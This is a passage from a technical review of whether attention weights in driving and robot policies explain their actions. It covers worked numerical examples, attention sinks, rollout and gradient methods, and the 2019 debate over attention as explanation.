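Benabdelouahad and colleagues consider their most important finding to be how the minimal and complete agents differ in calm phases, when the risk score is below 0.2. In 16 of the 26 scenarios where both agents had enough calm moments to compare, the complete agent gave other road users more attention than the minimal agent did. The researchers report an average gap of 151 per cent. They call this pattern a "vigilance prior", a habit of monitoring other vehicles, and attribute it to the TTC penalty.

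That average covers only the 16 scenarios with a gap in the expected direction. In the other 10, the gap was absent or reversed. This split is compatible with chance, because one at least as uneven would occur about a third of the time if each agent were equally likely to have the higher attention in any scenario (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.33).

Averaging percentages also exaggerates the gap. In one scenario, attention is 0.6 per cent in the minimal agent and 4.2 per cent in the complete agent, which the researchers report as a 564 per cent increase. In another, it is 7.7 and 14.4 per cent, a larger difference in attention but an increase of only 86 per cent. Including the ten missing scenarios would not fully fix this. Suppose attention is 2 per cent in the minimal agent and 4 per cent in the complete agent in one scenario, and the reverse in another. The changes are +100 and −50 per cent,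 which average +25 per cent, although both agents have the same attention overall. Over all 50 scenarios and all levels of risk, the complete agent gives other road users 5.6 per cent of its attention and the minimal agent 4.2 per cent. That is about a third more, much less than 151 per cent.

The agent never receives the time-to-collision (TTC) penalty in the calm phases that the researchers analyse. The risk score in these phases is below 0.2, which means a TTC above 2.4 seconds, and the penalty applies only below 1.5 seconds. The proposed mechanism is therefore indirect. The agent could still learn to monitor vehicles in advance, because training takes later rewards into account, but the collision penalty, which all three agents receive, could teach the same behaviour.

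There is also little sign that the extra attention made the complete agent safer. Eight of its 50 drives ended early because it collided or left the road, but none of the minimal agent's did. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two agents were equally reliable (p ≈ 0.006 in Fisher's exact test). A success rate of 97.4 per cent implies only one or two failures in 50 typical scenarios, so these 50 may have been unusually hard for the complete agent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues do not discuss the difference or separate the collisions from the other failures.

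The researchers acknowledge that the agents drive differently and soon face different situations in the same scenario. They therefore describe the gap as a property of each agent's learned attention rather than as the result of a controlled comparison. V-Max would allow a controlled comparison, because both agents receive exactly the same observation at the first step after the recorded second. The researchers report that the gap is present from this step, but they show it for only three scenarios. Comparing the first step in all 50 scenarios would rule out any effect of different driving. Giving both networks the same recorded observations throughout would provide many more comparisons.

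### One trained network for each reward

All three agents started training with the same random seed, 42, so Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only the reward differs between them. They rely on this argument most for five scenarios in which attention on other road users rises with risk in the complete agent but falls in the minimal one. In one of these scenarios, the correlation between attention and risk is +0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal one.

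Networks that share a seed start out the same, but their training diverges once a different reward changes one update. The agents then choose different actions and gather different experience, which moves the networks further apart. Even a trivial change in the reward, such as a comfort bonus of 0.21 instead of 0.20, might lead to noticeably different attention. That difference would reflect the sensitivity of training, not what the reward encourages. With only one network per reward, the researchers can't tell these two explanations apart, however many scenarios they test. They would need several networks per reward to see whether attention varies more between rewards than between training runs with the same reward. The success rates already come from three runs per reward, so many of the networks needed for this comparison may already exist.

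The choice of scenarios adds to the problem, because the researchers searched for reversals among the 16 scenarios where the complete agent's correlation was strongest. Another agent would probably have weaker correlations in these scenarios, even if the two were equally responsive overall. The paper doesn't give the number of reversals in the opposite direction. One of its three detailed examples is hardly a reversal, since the minimal agent's correlation there is −0.08.

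The evidence about the basic agent is weaker still. The researchers ran it on only three scenarios, a total of 157 steps, and it crashed in two. These scenarios were probably not typical, because an agent that succeeds 96.7 per cent of the time would fail in at least two of three typical scenarios only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The agent's attention also varied widely between scenarios. The road received 47.6 per cent in one, so if the reported average of 63.2 per cent weights the scenarios equally, the other two averaged about 71 per cent. The 7.1 per cent figure for the route comes from the same three scenarios.

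Benabdelouahad and colleagues limit their claims to how the network represents the scene, and they warn that analysing attention is no substitute for safety testing. The weights do show that the three networks process scenes differently. But the researchers also propose using attention to check whether a reward has taught an agent to monitor other vehicles. An engineer running this check wants to know whether the agent will respond to a vehicle, so the proposal depends on a link between attention and action that the paper does not examine.

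### The task stays the same in this comparison

The study varies the reward but not the task. Each scenario has one planned route, which all three agents receive. A high share of attention on the waypoints shows that the route plays a large part in the first stage of the computation, but not that the agent would weight the traffic differently if it had to turn left instead of right.

For a given query and head, a new route can move weight from one car to another only if the query or the cars' keys contain information about the route. Here the 16 queries never change, and the keys contain no route information if the encoder processes each token separately before this layer. The four later layers could still combine the route with the traffic, but their effects would not appear in the recorded weights.

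Replacing the ten waypoints at a recorded moment with those of another route would show how much the weights depend on the task. Attention changes with instructions in some other systems, such as the driving model VLG-Drive, whose camera attention shifts with the route command.

### Training attention to match a mask

In the V-Max agents, attention is a by-product of learning to drive, but designers can also train it directly. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does this for a policy that learns by imitation from three forward-facing cameras in the CARLA simulator. For every training image, the researchers made a mask that marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, road signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. They based the masks on their assumptions about where a driver would look.

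Training then minimises the sum of an action loss and an attention loss. The action loss measures how far the steering and acceleration are from those of the expert driver. The attention loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions:

attention loss = Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ/Aⱼ)

Mⱼ is the share of the mask in image patch j, and Aⱼ is the attention on that patch in the last of four attention layers, averaged over heads and queries. Suppose an image has four patches and the mask covers two of them equally. If the attention is 0.25 on every patch, the loss is 0.69. If it is 0.45 on each covered patch and 0.05 on each of the others, the loss falls to 0.11.

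Porres and colleagues multiply the attention loss by ten, so the even distribution gives a loss of 6.9. Errors of 0.1 in both steering and acceleration, on scales from −1 to 1, add 0.1 in total. The size of a loss doesn't translate directly into its influence on training, but this weighting clearly creates strong pressure to match the mask.

Driving improved with the attention loss, especially when there was little training data. After training on four hours of recorded driving, the success rate in an unfamiliar town was 65 per cent with the loss and 16 per cent without it. With 14 hours, the rates were 79 and 41 per cent. With 55 hours of more varied data, the success rates differed by only 3 percentage points, although a score for avoiding infractions rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Porres and colleagues repeated each driving test three times, which accounts for chance variation in the traffic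 but not in training.

These gains suggest that the attention loss changed how the network drives as well as how its attention maps look. But the attention weights may not be the reason for the gains. To match the masks, the network has to learn to recognise cars, pedestrians and lane markings, which could improve its driving whatever the attention weights are. The researchers compare their method to training a driving network on extra perception tasks, such as labelling the image.

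They also report that the original policy's maps were far from readable even when it drove perfectly. In one scene, both versions correctly brake for a pedestrian, but only the version trained with the attention loss has a map that makes sense to people. In a poster on the same work, Porres and colleagues say the more interpretable weights "weakly segment" the chosen kinds of object. The loss does reward this, but such weights don't show that the braking depended on the pedestrian. Weight on the pedestrian is also weaker evidence of the policy's own priorities when the designers trained the policy to put it there.

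The masks also give equal weight to every marked pixel, so a large object receives more than a small one. A parked car that covers 40 patches has 20 times the target weight of a pedestrian who covers two, even if the pedestrian is about to step into the road. The policy receives the route command as a token, but the masks don't depend on it, so the target weights for an image are the same whether the car is about to turn left or right. The attention loss therefore discourages the weights from varying with the task, and identical maps for both turns would reveal little about whether the policy treats them differently.

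### Building a preference into the weights

Designers can also change the weights without a training target by adding fixed numbers to the scores before the softmax. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses this method in the network that predicts collision risk for the reward. The added numbers favour recent moments, on the assumption that they matter most for predicting risk. The tokens are the last ten moments, each with its traffic state and the car's acceleration, so each weight applies to a whole moment and not to a particular vehicle.

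The bias added to the score of moment j, counted from 0 for the oldest to 9 for the latest, is

Bⱼ = 0.2 × (j − 9)

The latest moment gets a bias of 0 and the oldest −1.8. If the learned scores were all equal, ordinary attention would give each moment a weight of 0.10. With the bias, the latest would receive 0.21 and the oldest 0.035, about a sixth as much. The published maps show the highest scores at the most recent moments. This confirms that the bias works as intended, but much of the pattern would appear in an untrained network too. The paper also plots the learned scores without the bias, and a reader would have to look at those to see what training contributed.

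The study also tested how the predicted risk responds to a change in input. In one traffic state with a possible collision, the experimenters changed the car's latest action from strong acceleration to strong braking. The predicted risk fell from 0.99 to 0.29 with the biased attention, but only from 0.042 to 0.039 with ordinary attention. The biased predictor's output therefore depended heavily on the latest action in that state, which its attention weights alone could not have established. However, the test covers only that state, and the two predictors were trained separately and gave very different risks for the original action, so the bias may not account for the whole difference.

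## How can a heavily weighted input have little effect on the action?

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a value before it adds up the results, but an attention map shows only the weights. In the running example, the ego vehicle, car A and car B have weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. Suppose their values are single numbers: 0.2 for the ego vehicle, 0.1 for car A and −2.0 for car B. The layer's output is then

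0.090 × 0.2 + 0.665 × 0.1 + 0.245 × (−2.0) ≈ −0.405

Car A has almost three times the weight of car B, yet nearly all of this output comes from car B.

### Weight, contribution and deletion

An experimenter could test each token by setting its value to zero or by deleting it. The table gives the output in each case, calculated from unrounded weights.

| | Ego vehicle | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
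| Weight | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Value | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| Contribution (weight × value) | 0.018 | 0.067 | −0.489 |
| Output with this value set to zero | −0.423 | −0.471 | 0.085 |
| Output with this token deleted | −0.465 | −1.408 | 0.112 |

Setting a token's value to zero leaves all the weights unchanged, so the output changes by exactly that token's contribution. Deleting a token also redistributes its weight to the remaining tokens. Deleting car A raises car B's weight to 0.731 and changes the output by 1.003, while deleting car B changes the output by 0.517. Car A therefore ranks first by deletion, as it does by weight, but car B ranks first by contribution.

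If o is the original output, deleting token i changes it by

aᵢ(o − vᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

The effect of deleting a token depends on how far its value is from the output, so a token can make a large contribution and still have no deletion effect. If car A's value were −1.408, the same as the output from the other two tokens alone, its contribution would be −0.937, but deleting it would not change the output.

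With its original value of 0.1, car A affects the output mainly by taking weight away from car B. A parked van with the same score and a value of 0 would have almost the same effect, giving an output of −0.471. A report that "removing car A" had a large effect is therefore ambiguous without a description of what happened to the other weights.

### Routes around and after the attention layer

A change in the attention output may not change the action. Leurent and Mercat's network adds the attention output to the ego vehicle's encoded state before the decoder estimates the rewards. Suppose the matching entry of that state is 3.0 and the attention output enters the sum unchanged. The decoder then receives 2.595 with both cars present, 1.592 without car A and 3.112 without car B. If the ego vehicle slows only when this number is below 1, deleting either car does not change the action. Adding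 the ego vehicle's own state keeps the number above 1 in all three cases but does not change the attention map.

Later layers can also discard a difference in the attention output. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative input. If such a unit received the attention output directly, it would output 0 for both −0.405 and −1.408, so deleting car A would have no effect beyond that unit. Deleting car B would change the unit's input to 0.112, which it would pass on. Car A's contribution can also disappear if two heads each give it a weight of 0.665 and supply the same value, but the next transformation adds one head's output and subtracts the other's.

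Leurent and Mercat's policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward, so a heavily weighted input also has no effect on the action if it changes every estimate by the same amount. Suppose a lorry makes a collision more likely whatever the ego vehicle does, and lowers the estimates for the three actions from 9, 8 and 7 to 6, 5 and 4. The policy is trained to estimate rewards accurately, so it may well give the lorry a high weight, but it takes the first action with or without the lorry.

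### Mixed tokens, averages and stand-ins

An attention weight on a token measures attention to one vehicle only if the token still describes that vehicle alone. This is true in the ego-attention network, which encodes each vehicle separately and has one attention layer. In a transformer with several layers, each layer mixes information from other tokens into every token. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) points out that this mixing makes the weights in later layers unreliable as explanations.

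For example, in the first of two layers, car A's token might put 0.8 of its attention weight on car B, which is about to cut across car A's path. In the second layer, the ego vehicle's query puts 0.7 on car A's token and 0.2 on car B's. A map of the second layer would highlight car A, but much of the information drawn from that token would be about car B.

Averaging attention weights can hide which ones affect the action. Benabdelouahad and colleagues average their maps over all heads and 16 queries. Suppose fifteen queries put 0.30 on car A and nothing on car B, while the sixteenth puts 0.90 on car B and nothing on car A. The averages are 0.28 for car A and 0.06 for car B. If the later layers rely mainly on the sixteenth query, car B determines the action even though its average weight is a fifth of car A's.

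Deleting a heavily weighted input can also leave the action unchanged if a similar input remains. Suppose two cars approach close together, each with a weight of 0.4 and a value of −1, and the ego vehicle has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0. The output is −0.8. Deleting either car raises the other's weight to 0.667, and the output becomes −0.667. Deleting both gives an output of 0. If the policy brakes whenever the output is below −0.5, it still brakes after either car is deleted, but not after both are. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the single deletions that the policy ignores the cars. This problem is likely to be common in policies that receive each road user at five successive moments, because deleting one moment leaves four near-copies.

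### Weight on the ego vehicle

In the last image of Leurent and Mercat's left-turn example, the attention weight is on the ego vehicle itself as it drives on. Its own state need not have become more important, because the weights must sum to one even when no other car is relevant. The network also adds the ego vehicle's state to the decoder's input regardless of its attention weight.

A high weight on the ego vehicle is better evidence about the other cars' influence than about the ego vehicle's. If the ego vehicle has a weight of 0.95 in both heads, the other cars share 0.05 in each, and with values no larger than 2 they can contribute at most 0.1 per head. The weight must be high in both heads to show that the other cars contribute little. Earlier in the same turn, only one head has its weight on the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle waits for another car.

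The ego vehicle's value may still carry information, such as whether the road is clear. An experimenter could check by keeping the weights fixed and replacing this value with the one from another scene. If the estimates stay the same, the content of the value has little influence in the original scene.

### Attention sinks

Language and image models often contain attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of weight but supply little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives as examples the marker that opens a text and background patches in an image. By one threshold it cites, a sink must receive 1,000 times the average attention. No vehicle in a list of 15 could meet this threshold, because the maximum weight of 1 is only 15 times the average. The ego vehicle can therefore be compared to a sink only in the effect of its weight.

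A sink with a small value lets a head do almost nothing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that the output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the values' lengths:

‖o‖ ≤ Σᵢ aᵢ‖vᵢ‖

If 0.9 of the attention weight is on a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest is on value vectors of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.19.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that the same pattern of attention weights can have little effect or a substantial one. In a null operation, a head puts its weight on a near-zero value when no update is needed. In a broadcast, many tokens receive the same substantial value from one source. In a small experiment, they trained a single attention head to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. The head learned to make the first group attend to a token whose value was close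 to zero. Weight that moves to the ego vehicle when the road clears resembles this behaviour, but nobody has published the value vectors needed to confirm the resemblance.

Fesser and colleagues also found both mechanisms in large image models. For the null kind, setting the sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representations of the image patches, but removing the attention to the sink did change them. Likewise, in the example, zeroing car A's small value moves the output by 0.067, while deleting car A moves it by 1.003. A token with a near-zero value can therefore still matter, because it takes attention weight that would otherwise go to other tokens.

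Small values can still affect the output. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) found that sink values in a language model tend to point slightly against the values of other tokens, so they partly cancel what those tokens add. Shrinking the sink's value made the model's predictions steadily worse. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that sink values oppose other tokens' values in a similar way in five models.

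### Sinks in driving and robot policies

*Discrete-WAM* (2026) describes a driving policy trained on recorded driving and then with reinforcement learning. Its attention maps highlight lanes and vehicles, but also the sky. Each point on the averaged map combines 11,520 weights (18 layers × 16 heads × 40 queries for future actions). To test whether the policy uses the sky, the researchers masked the top third of the front camera's image. The planned path's average error rose from 0.770 to 0.772 metres, while attention moved to the road, vehicles and signs.

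The researchers conclude that the sky probably acts as a sink or a store for general information about the scene. They call the lower part of the front image essential for accurate planning, but when they removed it and kept only the top third, the error rose by just one centimetre, to 0.780 metres. The side cameras and earlier observations may have supplied the missing information, or the average may mostly reflect easy scenes in which the car just continues as before. The experiment shows that attention on the sky is weak evidence of its importance, but it gives almost as little evidence that the policy needs the road in the front image.

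*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed tests of a robot policy that handles several kitchen tasks. The policy plans 50 actions, carries out the first five and plans again. Its input starts with a marker that is the same in every scene. In one layer, this marker gets 0.780 of the attention weight, while all the words of the instruction together get 0.112 and the images get 0.012. But the marker's value vector has a length of only 0.73, compared with medians of 6.19 for words and 12.50 for image tokens.

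Zheng and colleagues altered the marker in three ways. They measured how much the planned actions changed in 15 starting situations and how often the robot succeeded in 250 attempts.

| Change to the marker | Median change in planned actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 |
| Value replaced by the one from another scene | 0.003 | 107 |
| Token masked, its weight redistributed | 0.036 | 116 |
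| Value set to zero, weights unchanged | 0.238 | 140 |

Replacing the value had almost no effect, so the marker's weight gives no information about which objects in the kitchen matter. The value still affects the policy's actions, but as a constant that is nearly the same everywhere. Zeroing it had a much larger effect than masking the token, the opposite of the result for car A. Success also improved when the constant was removed, by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in a second, so an input can influence the actions and make them worse. Zheng and colleagues limit the finding to the one trained network.

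They also tested the tokens for the first and last of the 50 planned actions, which have slightly more than an even share of the weight within the plan. Replacing the direction of their value vectors lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on which scene supplied the replacements. Doing the same to the third and fourth actions lowered it by 28.4 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the robot carries out the third and fourth actions but never the last. It still shows that extra weight is a poor guide to which tokens the robot's success depends on.

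Designers can add components to a model to absorb surplus attention weight. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot policy with extra learned tokens and a learned sink in every attention layer. In a published attention map made with these additions, the attention follows the popcorn bag that the robot is reaching for. The map is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the robot's movement depends on the bag. Fesser and colleagues found that similar extra tokens in image models moved the sinks without eliminating either kind of sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing an image sink from certain vision-language models changed the attention map but left the answers nearly the same. An attention map can therefore become clearer even if the model's behavior barely changes.

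### Including the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the value it applies to, measured after the head's output transformation:

‖aᵢ f(xᵢ)‖

Here f(xᵢ) is the transformed value of token i. In the language model BERT, the markers between passages had large weights but short vectors, so their contributions were small. In the example, the measure gives 0.018 for the ego vehicle, 0.067 for car A and 0.489 for car B, so it ranks the three correctly by contribution.

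It leaves out direction. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite ways cancel, but this measure gives both a high score. Cunningham and Cirone therefore also take into account whether a token's vector points the same way as the output:

cᵢ = (o · aᵢvᵢ) / ‖o‖²

These contribution weights sum to 1 and can be negative. In the example they are −0.04 for the ego vehicle, −0.16 for car A and 1.21 for car B, so the first two slightly oppose the result and car B more than accounts for it.

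Cunningham and Cirone tested the measures on four language models by removing the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. However, the researchers removed tokens by setting their values to zero, and left sinks out of the main comparison. The results are therefore good evidence about contributions but weaker evidence about deletion. Contribution weights would rank car A well below car B, although deleting car A changes the output more.

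### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema, addresses the mixing of tokens. It averages the heads in each layer and arranges the weights in a matrix W, with one row for each query. Half of each token is assumed to come from the attention output and half from the token's previous state, which the layer adds back:

Ã = 0.5W + 0.5I

The matrix I stands for each token's link to itself. Multiplying these matrices from layer to layer gives the share of each original input.

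In the two-layer example, suppose that in the first layer car A's token takes 0.2 from itself and 0.8 from car B, and the other two tokens take only from themselves. After the adjustment, car A's token is 0.6 car A and 0.4 car B. In the second layer, the ego vehicle's weights on itself, car A and car B change from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Rollout then gives car A 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, and car B 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.24. Car B's rollout value is higher than car A's, although its raw weight in the second layer is less than a third as large.

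Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the greatest flow that could reach each input. It gives 0.35 for car A and 0.45 for car B. These numbers are upper limits and need not sum to 1 across inputs.

In a six-layer text model, raw attention weights in the final layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out a word, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a second model, where the measures were compared with gradients instead, none had a correlation above 0.14. How much rollout helps evidently varies widely between networks.

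Rollout ignores the values and assumes that half of every token comes from its previous state, whatever the sizes of the vectors. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds that rollout treats information flow as linear and leaves out the nonlinear steps between attention layers. For the single-layer example with weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, rollout gives 0.545, 0.333 and 0.122. Car A still has 2.7 times the share of car B, so the original error remains.

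Rollout also gives the same map for every output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. For a driving policy, a reader would have to use one map to explain both the estimate for accelerating and the estimate for slowing down.

### Weighting attention by gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with a method that passes relevance back through the layers and produces a separate map for each output. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses a simpler version. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, discards negative gradients, and averages over heads before combining layers.

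Suppose the score for accelerating rises by one point whenever the attention output does. The gradients for the three weights are then equal to the values, 0.2, 0.1 and −2.0. Discarding the negative gradient gives a map for accelerating with 0.018 for the ego vehicle, 0.067 for car A and zero for car B. If the score for braking falls by one point when the output rises, its map has 0.489 for car B and zero for the others. Having a map for each action separates reasons to accelerate from reasons to brake, which neither raw weights nor rollout can do. However, a reader who sees only the map for accelerating would miss car B, which counts most strongly against accelerating.

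Gradients also reduce a head's weight when the later layers make little use of its output. *GMAR* (2025) applies this to attention rollout, using gradients to weight the heads instead of averaging them equally.

But a gradient describes only small changes. If the attention output of −0.405 goes to a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, the gradient is zero, so every car has a value of zero on the map. Yet deleting car B would make the unit's output positive. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a partial remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at several points between a neutral input and the real one. The result depends on the choice of neutral input, so an empty road and a row of zeros may produce different values.

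Weighting attention by gradients doesn't cover the ego vehicle's direct route to the decoder either, because no attention weight applies there. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers who want to know which inputs mattered should use methods that score the inputs themselves instead of attention. These methods include taking gradients with respect to the inputs, passing relevance back through the layers, and erasing inputs. The paper doesn't endorse any one of them. In Leurent and Mercat's network, gradients with respect to the inputs would include both routes for the ego vehicle's speed. Taking the gradient of the difference between the two highest reward estimates would also help, because the lorry that lowers all the estimates equally would then have a gradient of zero.

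## What did the dispute over attention as explanation establish?

Bastings and Filippova's advice to score inputs directly came out of a dispute among language researchers that began in 2019. Most experiments in the dispute used small text classifiers. A typical classifier processed a text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the words in both directions, so each word's vector also contained information about the words around it. A single attention layer then computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction.

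### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should rank the words in much the same order as other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital records, questions about short texts and pairs of sentences.

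For the comparison of rankings they used gradients and a leave-one-out measure, which deletes one word and records how far the prediction moves. They compared each ranking with the attention weights by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In the running example, car A has the largest weight, followed by car B and then the ego vehicle, but car B's contribution is larger in size than car A's. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

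| Texts | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that encodes each word separately before the attention layer. Its weights agree much better with the gradients, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder reduces agreement by mixing information from different words.

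A low τ can also come from noise. Most words in a long review hardly matter, but their order affects τ as much as the order of the few that do. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, the τ between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between either one and attention.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out another weakness in the comparison, drawing on work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of such measures. Agreement between two measures is a good test only if one of them is nearly correct. A low τ shows that attention and gradients can't both be right about the ranking, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

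### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held a large weight.

Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for classification. In one film review, much of the weight was on the word "waste", and the model rated the review as clearly negative. The search moved the weight to "was" without changing the rating. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. Many of the substitute weights came close to the maximum, whereas swapping the weights of car A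 and car B in the running example gives only 0.10.

The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model had detected the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably.

Shuffling the weights makes little difference when the vectors are alike. If every value in the driving example were −0.4, the output would be −0.4 under any weights. With the actual values of 0.2, 0.1 and −2.0, the six possible arrangements of the weights give outputs from −0.02 to −1.29. The shuffling results therefore partly reflect the use of recurrent encoders, and a policy that encodes each vehicle separately could behave quite differently.

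### Erasing weights in ranked order

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the encoder had transformed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes.

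Erasing the largest weight nearly always moved the prediction more than erasing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, neither erasure changed the decision, even though these models usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think several sentences often contain the same evidence.

They therefore erased weights one after another until the decision changed. If a ranking identifies the most important weights, erasing them in that order should change the decision after few erasures. Erasing in order of attention often took fewer erasures than erasing in random order. In every model with an encoder, though, the texts in which gradient order was faster than attention order outnumbered those in which it was slower by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention order did about as well as gradient order or better.

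This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because each ranking is judged by what happens to the decision, and the unimportant words at the bottom of the ranking affect the result less. It also confirms that mixing before the attention layer is a large part of the problem. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder verdict than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

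### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from substituted weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result. This is true even of the driving example with three tokens, where weights of 0.725 on the ego vehicle, 0 on car A and 0.275 on car B give the same output of −0.405 as the original weights. But the trained network did not compute those weights, and perhaps no trained network would. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that substitute weights are evidence against attention as explanation only if one model can produce such weights consistently for all its inputs.

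They proposed four tests and ran them on the yes-or-no classification tasks from the earlier paper.

One test retrains the model with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If the model does as well as before, the task doesn't need attention, so finding substitute weights for that task proves little. On two datasets of news texts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore left both datasets out of their later tests.

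Another test measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary by comparing eight models trained from different random seeds. The weights changed surprisingly little on short film-review sentences. But on hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable.

Another test freezes the recurrent model's attention weights and uses them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help the simpler model too.

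The last test trains a complete second model to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. On all four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models that matched the original F1 scores with considerably different weights, at an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two tokens gives a divergence of 0.37. On most tasks, however, the second model imitated the original less accurately as its weights moved further away. Jain and Wallace's search, which altered the weights for one text at a time, had made them look much easier to change than they were for a whole model.

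The table gives F1 scores for the tests with uniform and frozen weights.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
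| Simple, frozen weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, frozen weights from the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did worse with the second model's weights than with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. The comparison is not quite fair for diabetes, because the second model's own score had dropped to 0.690 on that task.

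The inference also has a gap, because the recurrent model computed the frozen weights after processing the whole text, so the weights can encode its prediction. If it always put its weight on a comma in good reviews and on a full stop in bad ones, the simple model could learn to tell good reviews from bad by the punctuation. Weights that help the simple model therefore contain information about the answer, but the words they highlight may not have driven the original prediction.

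### One explanation or the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Some writers they cite require an explanation to be plausible but not necessarily faithful. By that standard, a second set of weights doesn't refute the first, and only people can judge whether an explanation makes sense. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for the prediction. For that purpose, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the existence of alternative weights should give pause to anyone looking for one faithful explanation.

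The two papers therefore disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace's argument depends on the premise that a faithful explanation rules out very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument depends on the premise that attention weights have meaning only together with the network that computes them. Both premises can be true, and the trained second models satisfy both, since they are whole networks that make almost the same predictions as the originals with very different attention maps. A correct prediction is thus poor evidence that its attention map is the only possible one. The map may still be right about its own network, because two networks can reach the same answer from different words.

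This argument doesn't apply to Serrano and Smith's results, because they compare rankings within one trained model. Their results are the better guide for someone inspecting a single driving policy.

### Misleading weights

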